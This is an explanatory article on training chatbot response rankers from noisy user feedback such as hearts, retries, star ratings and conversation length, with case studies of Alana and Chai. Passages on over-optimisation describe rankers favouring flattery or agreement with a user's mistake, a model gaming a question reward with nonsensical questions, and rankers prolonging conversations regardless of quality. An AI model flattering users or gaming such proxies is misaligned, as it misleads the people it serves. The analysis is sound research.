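# Noisy user feedback as a training target for systems that rank language model responses

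## How user feedback becomes a score for ranking replies

A chatbot's large language model writes a reply by drawing each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same message usually give different replies, and one is often better. Many developers therefore add a response ranker, a model that scores candidate replies so that the chatbot can show the user the highest-scoring one. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) describes a ranker for a voice chatbot in which several separate programs each proposed a reply. In newer systems, a single language model often supplies all the candidates.

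A ranker learns from examples of good and bad replies. Developers can pay annotators to read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. They then train a reward model, which learns to predict a judgement or a user signal for a reply, and use its predictions to rank replies or to train the language model itself. With paid annotators, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is expensive, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

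Large numbers of users react to replies without being paid. They tap a heart, ask for another answer or close the app, but they rarely compare two replies side by side. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that a product would have to ask people explicitly for such comparisons, whereas clicks and likes on a single reply arise in ordinary use. The typical training example from a live chatbot is therefore one reply labeled yes or no.

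### One reply from start to finish

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole loop from user feedback to ranked replies. It comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Suppose a user writes that her flight is cancelled and she has to spend the night at the airport. The language model generates four candidate replies. One offers sympathy, one lists hotels, one asks where she was going, and one changes the subject.

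The reward model reads each candidate together with the recent conversation and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the user will react well. If the scores are 0.48, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.20, the chatbot shows the question about her destination, which scored 0.62, and discards the rest. This method, best-of-N selection, generates N candidates (here, four) and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Some papers call it rejection sampling or sample-and-rerank.

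Under the simplest of Chai's labelling rules, a reply is labelled 1 if the user writes again and 0 if they don't. For example, if the chatbot asks a user where she was going and she answers that she was on her way to a wedding, the chatbot's question goes into the dataset with the label 1, together with the preceding conversation.

The next reward model is trained on millions of such records. A common training rule, binary cross-entropy, penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. If the model predicted a 0.62 probability that the user would continue, the penalty is about 0.48 if she continues and about 0.97 if she leaves. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty. The new reward model then replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

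The data does not include the three discarded candidates. No user saw them, so nobody knows whether the list of hotels would have helped her more. If a system always shows the top candidate, each new reward model is trained only on replies that the previous one ranked first.

### Choosing a reply or changing the language model

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the language model's weights, so it is quick to try, but the system has to generate N replies for every one it shows. The same reward model can also be used to train the language model. Irvine and colleagues mention Proximal Policy Optimization as an alternative but did not use it. This reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable.

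Best-of-N selection and training can also be combined. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took messages from user traffic, generated several candidate replies for each, and kept the top-scoring candidate if its score cleared a threshold. They then trained the language model on these replies, building the preference for high-scoring replies into the model.

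Choosing replies by score favors whatever the score rewards, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose one candidate in ten flatters the user and the reward model always scores a flattering reply above a plain one. The user then sees flattery 10% of the time with one candidate, 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) with four, and 81% with sixteen, although the language model is the same in each case. If the developer then trains the language model on the best-of-four picks until it reproduces them, its first attempts flatter 34% of the time, and a second round of best-of-four raises the rate to 81%.

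Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting from the original during training. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) had their models maximise the expected reward, divided by a constant, minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model. The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the constant sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement. The penalty slows the drift towards flattery in the example above but does not correct the score.

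### What users supply

Explicit feedback is a judgment that users give deliberately, through stars, thumbs or emoji reactions. Implicit feedback is what developers infer from behaviour such as replying, leaving, asking for a retry or coming back the next day. Researchers don't always use the terms this way. Han and colleagues, for example, call heart reactions implicit, although a user who taps a heart surely means to express approval.

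| Signal | What it judges | How often it occurs | Who decides to give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars on a reply | One reply | Chai asks for them on 5% of replies, according to Irvine and colleagues | The platform asks, and the user may ignore it |
| Rating at the end | A whole conversation | Shalyminov and colleagues had ratings for under half of their conversations | The platform asks, and the user may already have left |
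| Thumbs up or down | One reply | Seldom | The user, unprompted |
| Heart reaction | One reply | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, according to Han and colleagues | The user, unprompted |
| Retry | One reply | Every reply gets a label, since no retry counts as acceptance | The user, who wants a different answer |
| Continuing | One reply, or the last few | Every reply gets a label | Nobody; it is a by-product of use |
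| Returning | The user's whole experience | One observation per user per day | Nobody; it is a by-product of use |

Learning from rare signals takes more data. Han and colleagues compare versions of a chatbot using the standard error of a difference between two rates, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). By this formula, if a change raises heart reactions by a tenth, from 0.10% of replies to 0.11%, a developer needs roughly 800,000 replies from each version before the difference reaches the usual 95% threshold. If users continue the conversation after half of all replies, a rise of a tenth in that rate, to 55%, reaches the threshold with fewer than 800 replies from each version.

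Jaques and colleagues put buttons on their web page for voting single replies up or down and encouraged people to use them, but people did not vote often enough to provide a good training signal. The bot that the team trained on votes alone received fewer net upvotes than six of the seven bots it trained on other signals, such as laughter or positive sentiment in the user's messages. This ordering is weak evidence because the differences were small and each bot had only 40 ratings, but it fits the team's explanation that voting is a burden and that signals already present in the user's text are much more frequent.

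Users also give voluntary feedback at unrepresentative moments. Hearts on Meta AI clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and what Han and colleagues call AI bonding. What people type also depends on their mood. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no verdict on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Satisfied users mostly move on to the next request, so silence after a reply may mean satisfaction, indifference or an abandoned task.

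Implicit signals give every reply a label, so they don't depend on which users volunteer feedback, but they are ambiguous. A user may write again because the reply was delightful or to correct a mistake in it, and she may leave because she is bored or because she has what she came for. Developers have to settle such cases by rule. Nie and colleagues count a conversation as continuing if the user writes within ten minutes. Irvine and colleagues count a reply as engaging if at least K further user messages follow it, where K is a number they have to choose. If K is 1, only the last reply before the user leaves is labeled as not engaging, while if K is 4, the last four are.

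Whether users return is the signal closest to what a company ultimately wants, but it is also the hardest to use. To measure retention on day 30 (the share of users still active thirty days after their first use), a developer must keep a group of users on the same version of the chatbot for the whole month. Even then, the developer can't link the result to any particular reply. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions.

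### Random noise and bias

All these signals contain error, and the kind of error matters most. Random noise is error unrelated to the content of the reply, such as a user pressing the wrong button. Bias is error that systematically favours some kinds of reply.

Let p be the true approval rate of a reply, meaning the share of users who would approve of it if they judged it carefully. Pan and colleagues use a standard equation for what a developer sees instead. If a share μ of true approvals turns into recorded disapprovals, and a share ν of true disapprovals turns into recorded approvals, then

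observed rate = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

When positive and negative labels flip at the same rate e, a reply with true rate p has an observed rate of e + (1 − 2e)p. For example, if two replies have true rates of 0.7 and 0.6 and 30% of all labels flip at random, their observed rates are 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58 and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. The better reply still ranks higher, as it does for any e below 0.5. At e = 0.5, every reply has an observed rate of 0.5, so the rates no longer distinguish better replies from worse ones.

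Random noise increases the number of votes the developer needs to tell the two replies apart. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04, and since the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, the developer needs a little over six times as many. The observed rates are also closer to 0.5, where votes vary most, which raises the factor to nearly seven. Separating the replies at the usual threshold would take about 170 votes on each without noise and about 1,200 with it. A popular chatbot can easily collect 1,200 votes on a type of reply.

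An experiment at Meta suggests that reward models average out much of the disagreement between annotators. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of reply pairs. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator. On held-out pairs with unanimous verdicts, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. The annotators judged how engaging the replies were, and the team cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter labels.

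Bias, by contrast, can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The reply with a true rate of 0.7 and an observed rate of 0.58 corrects a mistake the user has made, while a second reply agrees with the mistake. Careful judges would approve of the second reply only 40% of the time, but because it is pleasant to read, half of those who should disapprove press thumbs up, and only 10% of the true approvals are lost. The equation gives it an observed rate of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.66, eight points above the correct reply.

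With 100 votes on each reply, the correct answer would still come out ahead by chance about one time in eight. With 1,000 votes on each, that would happen about once in 10,000 trials. By removing random noise, the extra votes make the wrong ranking almost certain.

A developer who knew the flip rates could correct the observed rate by subtracting ν and dividing by 1 − μ − ν, which recovers 0.7 and 0.4 in the example. But if the developer assumes that 30% of labels flip on every reply, the correction turns 0.66 into 0.9, and the agreeable wrong answer scores even higher than before. Pan and colleagues argue that flip rates in real feedback do vary from reply to reply. Nearly everyone will mark down an assistant that books a meeting for 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM. People disagree more about whether a reply should offer practical help or sympathy, so the recorded verdict depends on who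 gives it.

They add that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to determine these rates, so their method estimates them from a small set of trusted labels, which come from experts or repeated annotation. A developer who wants to find a bias in user feedback therefore needs some source of judgement other than those users' clicks.

### One rating for a whole conversation

Some feedback applies to a whole conversation, but the ranker has to choose individual replies. Shalyminov and colleagues had this problem with data from the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for voice chatbots, in which users could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. They gave each turn the rating of its conversation. They reasoned that most turns in a good conversation are good, so with enough conversations the difference between successful and unsuccessful turns would emerge.

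Copying a conversation's rating to each of its replies adds error even if every user rates perfectly. Suppose all conversations are the same length, and half get a high rating and half a low one. In the highly rated conversations 80% of replies are good, and in the others 40% are. Taking 100 replies from each group gives 120 good replies and 80 bad ones. Of these, 80 of the good replies (67%) and 20 of the bad ones (25%) receive a high label. In the equation above, μ is therefore 0.33 and ν is 0.25, so any gap in quality shrinks to 42% of its true size. That is nearly as much shrinkage as when 30% of labels flipped at random.

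The size of the dataset can also mislead. The Alexa Prize data held more than 100,000 rated conversations with nearly 3 million turns in total, or about 30 turns per rating. Copying a conversation's rating to each of its turns adds no new ratings, so the evidence grows with the number of conversations and much more slowly with the number of turns.

The argument that good turns will emerge also depends on each kind of reply appearing in a fair mix of conversations. Apologies do not, because a chatbot apologises after it has made an error. They appear mostly in conversations that were going badly, so they get low scores when the conversation's rating is copied to each reply, however well they repaired the situation. This is a bias, so collecting more conversations does not remove it.

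Signals on single replies have a milder form of the same problem. Nie and colleagues observed that users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The question may have made that answer possible, but it goes unrewarded in the training data, so the reward model comes to score long answers above clarifying questions.

### When the score becomes the target

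Conversation length, thumbs and hearts are proxy objectives, which developers measure and optimise in place of a quality they want but cannot measure directly. Irvine and colleagues base theirs on the explicit assumption that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. A proxy can track the desired quality well across ordinary replies and still fail to do so among the few that a reward model scores highest.

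Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the intended quality stalls or falls. This happens partly because selecting the highest scores also selects the largest scoring errors. Jaques and colleagues saw results that fit this description. Two of their models, trained with the drift penalty to elicit signals such as laughter and positive sentiment from users, elicited more of them than the original model did. But human judges, who rated each model on five 7-point scales, gave the original a total of 16.0 and the two trained models 12.2 and 11.3. The team suspected that its dataset was too small and had limited the models to a few repetitive kinds of conversation.

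Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Jaques and colleagues included a reward for asking questions because doing so is part of listening well. A model they trained without the drift penalty replied only with questions, each as long as the system allowed, and many made no sense.

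## Alana in the 2017 Alexa Prize: user ratings against conversation length

Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh entered a voice chatbot called Alana in the first Alexa Prize and reached the final. The team could train its response ranker on either of two signals from the same users. Amazon asked for a rating at the end of each conversation, while the conversation's length could be recorded without asking the user anything. Shalyminov and colleagues trained the same ranker on each signal. With equal amounts of data, the ratings produced the better ranker, and length produced a better one only when the team trained on more of it. They nonetheless concluded that developers no longer need the ratings.

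### How Alana chose a reply

According to *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the contest (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), a user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of 15 chatbots at random, without learning which university had built it. The user could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked for a spoken rating from 1 to 5.

*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) lists the seven bots that proposed replies in the semi-final version of Alana. Persona answered questions about Alana's tastes and deflected inappropriate remarks. An adapted version of an older rule-based chatbot made small talk. NewsBot searched summaries of news articles, and Factbot supplied fun facts, jokes and stories. Of the other three, one ran a quiz, one reported the weather and one looked up answers to factual questions.

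The ranker scored replies from only two of the seven bots, NewsBot and the small-talk bot, and only when fixed rules had not already picked a reply. If the quiz, Factbot, the weather bot, Persona or the question-answering bot had a reply, Alana used it, in that order of priority. If none of them did, Alana used a news item that continued a story already under discussion, if there was one. Otherwise, the ranker scored the remaining candidates. Fixed rules therefore chose many of the replies that users heard, and a better ranker could improve only the rest.

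The team's first ranker was a handcrafted formula that rewarded features such as questions and shared names, and penalised repetition and dull phrases. The second was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature of the reply and its context, such as a short run of words. The team replaced the linear model with a neural ranker for the final.

The neural ranker takes a candidate reply and the most recent turns of the conversation. A recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, converts each turn and the candidate into separate lists of numbers. The ranker adds up the lists for the earlier turns, then appends the candidate's list and other information, such as the sentiment of the text and the name of the bot that wrote the reply. A second network uses all this to compute a score between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between the score and the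 reply's label.

### From whole conversations to labelled replies

Alexa asked users how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, so the rating measured their interest in another conversation rather than the quality of any particular reply. Amazon had planned to record whole numbers, but Ram and colleagues added support for fractions after finding that many people preferred answers such as "three and a half".

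Between February and December 2017, Alana collected more than 200,000 dialogues with over 5 million turns, and users rated about half of the dialogues. Shalyminov and colleagues first removed turns that were not natural conversation, such as those from the quiz. They then dropped dialogues of fewer than three turns, because many came from people who had started the chatbot by accident. They also dropped the longest 5%, because some of those users kept repeating themselves. Together these outliers made up about 14% of the data.

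The upper limit suggests that length stops tracking quality in very long dialogues. Removing these dialogues keeps the worst examples out of the training data but leaves in shorter ones that grew for the same reason, such as one in which Alana misheard the user four times. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) considered the same problem for the whole contest, examined a random sample of conversations and judged the effect negligible. That may be true of the average conversation, but training on length rewards a ranker for choosing responses that prolong a conversation, including those that do so through misunderstandings.

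The team gave each remaining reply its dialogue's rating or length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Replies with values above 0.7 became positive examples, and those below 0.3 became negative ones. Ratings of 4 and 5 therefore counted as good, and 1 and 2 as bad. The team left out the middle range because they could not tell whether a 3 expressed approval or disapproval. Stricter cut-offs left too little data, and looser ones gave too weak a signal.

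The two rules can label the same reply in opposite ways. If a user talks to Alana for a long time and then rates the dialogue 2, every reply in it is a positive example for the length-trained ranker and a negative one for the rating-trained ranker. The length rule also gives a positive label to the last reply of a long dialogue, even if that reply made the user leave.

### What ratings and length have in common

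Before training on conversation length, the team used the Pearson correlation coefficient to check how closely it followed other signs of satisfaction. The coefficient is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The team also counted the turns in which users gave explicit feedback. Shalyminov's thesis, *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), gives "that's pretty cool" and "sounds dumb" as examples.

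| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and length | 0.11 |
| Rating and number of positive turns | 0.11 |
| Rating and number of negative turns | 0.04 |
| Length and number of positive turns | 0.67 |
| Length and number of negative turns | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that conversation length accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings (0.11 squared). The ratings also had almost no relationship with what users said during the conversation. Users who more often criticised Alana did not give it lower ratings on average.

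Shalyminov and colleagues found the correlation of 0.67 promising and took it as a reason to use length as a measure of satisfaction. But a longer dialogue has more turns in which the user can offer praise. The dialogues averaged about 25 turns. Suppose their standard deviation was also 25, and each turn had a 3% chance of containing praise, regardless of the dialogue's length. Length and the number of positive turns would then have a correlation of 0.66, even though users in long dialogues would be no more satisfied per turn than users in short ones.

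The same calculation gives 0.49 for criticism if it occurs in 1.25% of turns. The gap between 0.67 and 0.49 could therefore simply reflect that users praised Alana more often than they criticised it. These rates are invented, so the example does not prove that length is uninformative, but it shows that one would expect the reported correlations even if it were. A better test would compare length with the share of turns that contain praise.

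Shalyminov and colleagues found a low correlation between rating and length, but Venkatesh and colleagues report one of 0.81 from the same contest. Venkatesh and colleagues compared chatbots, using each one's average rating and median conversation time, whereas Shalyminov and colleagues compared single dialogues with one chatbot. One user may give a chatbot five stars because it is funny, and another may mark it down for knowing too little. Such differences in taste largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, so the averages show that better chatbots get both higher ratings and longer conversations. Amazon could therefore use average ratings to pick two of its three finalists. A ranker has to learn from individual dialogues with one chatbot, where the relationship is much weaker.

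A linear correlation can also miss a curved relationship. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's entry in a later Alexa Prize. The chatbot's average rating rose with the number of turns and with the number of people, places and things discussed, but eventually fell. The team suggests this may be because it had limited content, so long conversations stopped offering anything new. If Alana's ratings followed a similar curve, the rise and fall would partly cancel out in the correlation. A ranker that lengthened every conversation would also move more of them into the range where ratings fall.

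Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the length of the user's own messages too, but only up to about 12 characters. Paranjape and colleagues doubt that people enjoy giving short answers, since many of the chatbot's questions invited them and it often misunderstood longer ones. Users' commands and open questions were also associated with lower ratings than simple agreement was, possibly because people take the initiative when they dislike where a conversation is going. Rewarding replies for these patterns would teach the chatbot to discourage users from saying much, when the more likely problem was that it understood them poorly.

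The same data include a real example of the bias against apologies described in the previous section. Chirpy Cardinal had components for handling complaints, responding to offensive users, and replying when no other component had a good response. All of them were associated with lower ratings. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that this is because users encounter them in conversations that are already going badly.

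### Ratings won with equal data, and length won with more

Shalyminov and colleagues compared the two signals on a test that used neither as the right answer. They collected 24,982 replies that users had followed with praise, such as "great, thank you", and paired each with a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. A ranker's precision is the share of pairs in which it scored the praised reply higher, and guessing would give 0.5.

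| Ranker, with 500,000 examples | Trained on ratings | Trained on length |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ranker | 0.847 | 0.824 |
| Linear model | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| Dual encoder | 0.584 | 0.365 |

The dual encoder is a neural design that other researchers had published for task-oriented conversations. All three designs did better when trained on ratings than on length. For the neural ranker, the difference is about 575 test pairs, roughly seven times the standard error expected from the choice of pairs. Chance in the test set is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although retraining could change the result for either ratings or length.

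The team then gave the length-trained ranker more data. Only about half of the dialogues had a rating, but all of them had a length, so the team could build length datasets of up to 1,000,000 examples. The length-trained neural ranker's precision rose to 0.87, and it overtook the rating-trained version with slightly more than 500,000 examples. The rating-trained ranker's dataset stayed at 500,000 examples, so the experiment does not show how much that ranker would have improved with the same increase in data.

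A rated dialogue was thus more useful for training than an unrated one, but there were enough unrated dialogues to compensate. The better training target depends on how many users give ratings. *Athena 2.0* describes a chatbot from the 2021 contest that only about 20% of users rated (*Athena 2.0*, 2021). It had about five times as many dialogues as ratings, so the case for training on length is stronger than it was for Alana. If nearly all users gave ratings, training on length would provide almost no extra data.

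The linear model did worse when trained on conversation length than on user ratings, at every size of length dataset the team tried. Shalyminov and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its limited capacity, meaning that it can represent only simple patterns. The neural ranker apparently learned something useful from the additional dialogues that the linear model could not.

### What the test could not measure

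The wrong answers in the test were random replies, so most were probably unrelated to what the user had just said. In use, a ranker has to choose among replies that several bots wrote to the same message. A ranker could be good at rejecting a remark about pizza in a conversation about Bob Dylan but poor at choosing between two sensible remarks about him. The team used random replies because it could rarely find a good and a bad reply to exactly the same conversation.

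The praised replies may also have been mostly facts and jokes, since these naturally draw phrases such as "interesting fact" and "you're funny". Users would rarely say such things after a reply that corrected their mistake or a question that helped a shy user to talk, so those replies would rarely appear among the right answers. The ranker received the name of the bot behind each reply, so it could have scored well by learning which bots' replies tend to please people, without assessing whether a reply suited the conversation.

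Another reason for caution is that the handcrafted formula scored 0.478, slightly worse than guessing, yet had performed respectably with real users. During the semi-finals, Papaioannou and colleagues compared it with an earlier linear model trained on ratings. The formula received an average rating of 3.26 over 191 dialogues, and the linear model 3.28 over 272. They took this difference as evidence that training on user ratings improves the system.

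A difference of 0.02 is far too small to support that conclusion. Venkatesh and colleagues put the standard deviation of ratings across the contest at 1.5. With so few dialogues, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, and the 95% range runs from roughly 0.26 in favour of the formula to 0.30 in favour of the linear model. The team would have needed more than 40,000 rated dialogues for each ranker to distinguish a true difference of 0.02 from zero. It is therefore unclear from the live test whether the large gap between the two approaches in the offline test corresponds to anything users noticed.

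No live test compared the length-trained neural ranker with the rating-trained one. Papaioannou and colleagues entered the rating-trained version in the final. All the evidence for length comes from conversations in which other rankers and fixed rules had chosen the replies. A length-trained ranker may select replies that prolong a conversation without improving it, and an offline test on those earlier conversations cannot detect this. Chai Research later tested length as a training target on live users.

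One live experiment from the contest suggests that ratings and length can improve together. *Athena 2.0* reports a 22-day comparison between its chatbot's personalised method of choosing topics and an older set of rules. The average rating rose from 3.85 to 4.02 and the average length from 35.07 to 38.07, and both differences were statistically significant. The team counted only conversations of at least six turns in which the chatbot had proposed a topic, which is a weakness because the method of choosing topics could itself affect which conversations lasted that long. The experiment also changed the topics and measured the effect on both ratings and length, whereas a ranker trained on length optimises length directly.

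### How reliable a single rating is

Alexa users gave their ratings aloud when they wanted to stop talking, and many had started the conversation by accident. The *Athena 2.0* team was surprised to find that some people rated conversations of a single turn. Venkatesh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 in the ratings, slightly above the 1.41 that would result from picking whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between conversations, but they also found that users agreed little with one another. When they trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the rating from the words used, the duration and the number of turns, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings.

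Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, compared users' ratings with experts' judgements. They took 3,608 conversations with Gunrock, which won the 2018 contest. All were about films and ten turns long, so differences in length or between chatbots could not explain differences in the ratings. Users gave 44% of these conversations the top score of 5. In one of them, Gunrock repeatedly failed to recognise the Harry Potter films, asked the user to repeat the title and then changed the subject, until the user said they had to go.

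An expert reviewed 50 conversations that users had rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. This overstates the disagreement, because the expert could only match or lower a 5. To avoid this problem, a second comparison had two researchers read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make them more likely to talk to Alana again. The researchers agreed closely with each other, but their choices contradicted the order of the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs.

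| Difference between the users' ratings | Pairs in which the experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point difference therefore predicted the experts' choice little better than chance. This supports the decision by Shalyminov and colleagues to discard the middle of the scale, which excluded the least reliable comparisons by keeping good and bad examples at least two points apart. If Alana's users resembled Gunrock's, though, many of the remaining labels were still wrong by the experts' standard.

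The experts' judgments are also an imperfect standard. The experts read transcripts of conversations they had not taken part in, and one had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team. A user who enjoyed a clumsy conversation and gave it a 5 may have reported her experience accurately. The disagreement between users and experts comes from careless ratings, generous ratings and differences in taste, and only some of these are errors.

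### Cleaning the ratings

Liang and colleagues wanted to keep using ratings because they are plentiful and cheap to collect, so they built a model that cleans them in three stages. In the first, they replaced one turn of a real conversation with a random turn from another and trained a model to tell the real version from the altered one. This stage needs no ratings and teaches the model to recognise whether a conversation flows. The model also places each conversation in a mathematical space, where conversations that unfold in similar ways lie close together.

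In the second stage, they replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations, so a single careless 5 had little effect. In the third, they used 200 pairs that the experts had judged to estimate how much each rated conversation helped or harmed the model's predictions. The estimate relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants according to what each adds. They then removed the harmful conversations and retrained the model.

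On 203 further pairs, the finished model agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a similar model trained on the raw ratings. The first two stages alone reached 83.7%. When Liang and colleagues instead added the 200 expert pairs to the raw training data, agreement was only 74.9%, so a small number of trusted judgements helped far more as a filter than as extra examples. The margin of error on the 89.2% is about four percentage points, which is small compared with the gain.

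Averaging over similar conversations reduces random noise but not a bias that those conversations share. Only the expert judgements in the third stage can correct a shared bias, and only if the experts do not have it too.

The cleaned model also compares whole conversations, so a developer who wants to rank replies still has to work out which turns made one conversation better than another. Amazon used a more laborious method to get that information. According to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), trained annotators rated the 160,000 utterances in about 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations on five measures of quality.

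## Chai's companion chatbots: length, retries and stars tested on live users

Chai Research ran the live experiment that Alana's case lacked. Irvine and colleagues trained response rankers on several signals from Chai's app, gave each ranker to a separate group of users, and measured how long those users talked and whether they came back. A ranker trained to keep the conversation going produced the longest conversations, but a ranker trained to avoid retries brought back more users a month later. Training on star ratings had little effect on conversation length, although user ratings had worked better than length as training labels in Alana's offline test with equal data. The team did not report how training on stars affected retention.

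### Three labels for the same reply

In a blog post about the same experiments, Chai Research argues that paid annotators would be expensive, and also unreliable because engagement is harder to judge than accuracy. The team therefore took its labels from what users did after a reply.

The continuation label is again 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after the reply. The retry label is 1 if the user accepts the reply and 0 if she presses a button to replace it with a new one. The star label exists only for replies that a user has rated on a scale of one to four stars. It is 1 if the rating is at least s stars, and the team tried s = 2, 3 and 4.

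The retry and continuation labels can disagree. Suppose the user stranded at the airport receives the list of hotels, presses retry, prefers the second reply and talks for another half hour. The list gets a retry label of 0, but if it stays in the log ahead of the later messages, it gets a continuation label of 1. If a user reads a reply she loves and goes to bed, that reply gets a retry label of 1 and a continuation label of 0. The team also trained a ranker on a combined label, which is 1 only if the user continues and does not retry. This label is correctly 0 for the list of hotels, but it is also 0 for the reply the user loved.

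Some signals are also far more common than others. When the app was serving 70 million replies a day, Chai Research found that users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, which came to about 14 million retries and 700,000 star ratings a day. The company regards an edit, in which the user rewrites the chatbot's reply, as a sign of great frustration because it typically follows several failed retries.

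About 6 million conversations ended each day, or one for every 11 or so replies. Roughly 9% of replies therefore count as failures when K is 1, and roughly 18% when K is 2. Irvine and colleagues found that rankers trained with K = 2 produced longer conversations than those with K = 1, but raising K further did not help. A user may lose interest a message or two before she leaves, but a much earlier reply probably had little to do with her leaving.

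### Small rankers for a larger chatbot

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Chai had trained further for its app. The team built the rankers from GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, the smallest of which has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. Scoring a reply is easier than writing one. In most tests, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies and the ranker picked one.

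The team compared rankers in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. Each group had about 10,000 new users, and one group's chatbot had no ranker. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the test, so a large difference in behaviour afterwards is probably due to the ranker. This is the main advantage over Alana's offline test.

Adding feedback helped more than enlarging the ranker. The smallest GPT-2 model, trained on 12 million examples of the combined label, lengthened conversations by 28.0%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 32.8%. Across the four sizes tested, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a tenfold increase in training examples. This would be expected if much of the error in users' behaviour is random noise. It does not rule out a bias towards replies that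 prolong conversations, because such a bias would also lengthen them.

The ranker also worked with a chatbot that Chai had not trained. Without a ranker, Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J, produced conversations 16.4% longer than Chai's own version. Adding the smallest ranker, which chose among four replies, lengthened conversations by 36.9% with Chai's version and by 54.3% with Pygmalion, both compared with Chai's version alone. The ranker therefore affected conversation length more than the choice between the two chatbots did. The gains from Pygmalion and the ranker roughly add up, so the ranker had apparently learned something about replies in general and not only the quirks of one chatbot.

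Raising the number of candidate replies from four to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and raising it from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. The ranker could therefore still pick replies that kept people talking. But conversation length is not a way to detect over-optimisation here, because the rankers were trained to predict whether the conversation would continue. Replies that kept users talking by irritating them would also lengthen conversations.

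### What mean conversation length counts

Mean conversation length is the average number of messages per conversation in a test group. Chai Research describes it as an approximation of the company's real target, retention on day 30. Conversation length can be measured much sooner, so a test group doesn't have to use a bad ranker for a month.

A few very long conversations make the average length unstable. Of the 531,044 conversations on the app on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The conversations above 500 messages therefore contained at least twice as many messages in total as the shorter half. Irvine and colleagues found that the lengths roughly followed a power law with a slope of −1.8, so a conversation twice as long is about 3.5 times rarer. A distribution with that slope has no finite mean, so a sample average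 would tend to keep growing as the team collected more conversations.

To get a stable number, the team averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages. This can make an improvement look like a failure. If five conversations have 10, 10, 20, 60 and 100 messages, the average is 40. If a better ranker extends the last one to 110 messages, the team excludes it and the average falls to 25. The effect is far smaller in a test with thousands of conversations, most of them short. But because the metric excludes longer conversations, it cannot show whether a ranker draws some people into conversations of thousands of messages.

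Conversations also end for reasons unrelated to the reply. Users who did not pay could send and receive at most 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a spike at 70. If a user reaches the limit and does not return to the conversation, the continuation label marks the last reply as a failure, even if it was good.

When the team deliberately delayed replies, conversations also became shorter, by 3.0% with a one-second delay and 6.1% with a two-second delay, even though the replies themselves were no worse. A two-second delay would cancel nearly all the benefit of going from four candidates to eight, which also doubles the computation needed to generate replies. Irvine and colleagues therefore kept four candidates as their standard setting. A developer who compares rankers by conversation length has to keep their speed equal, or a slow ranker may appear to choose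 worse replies than it does.

### Most ratings were the maximum

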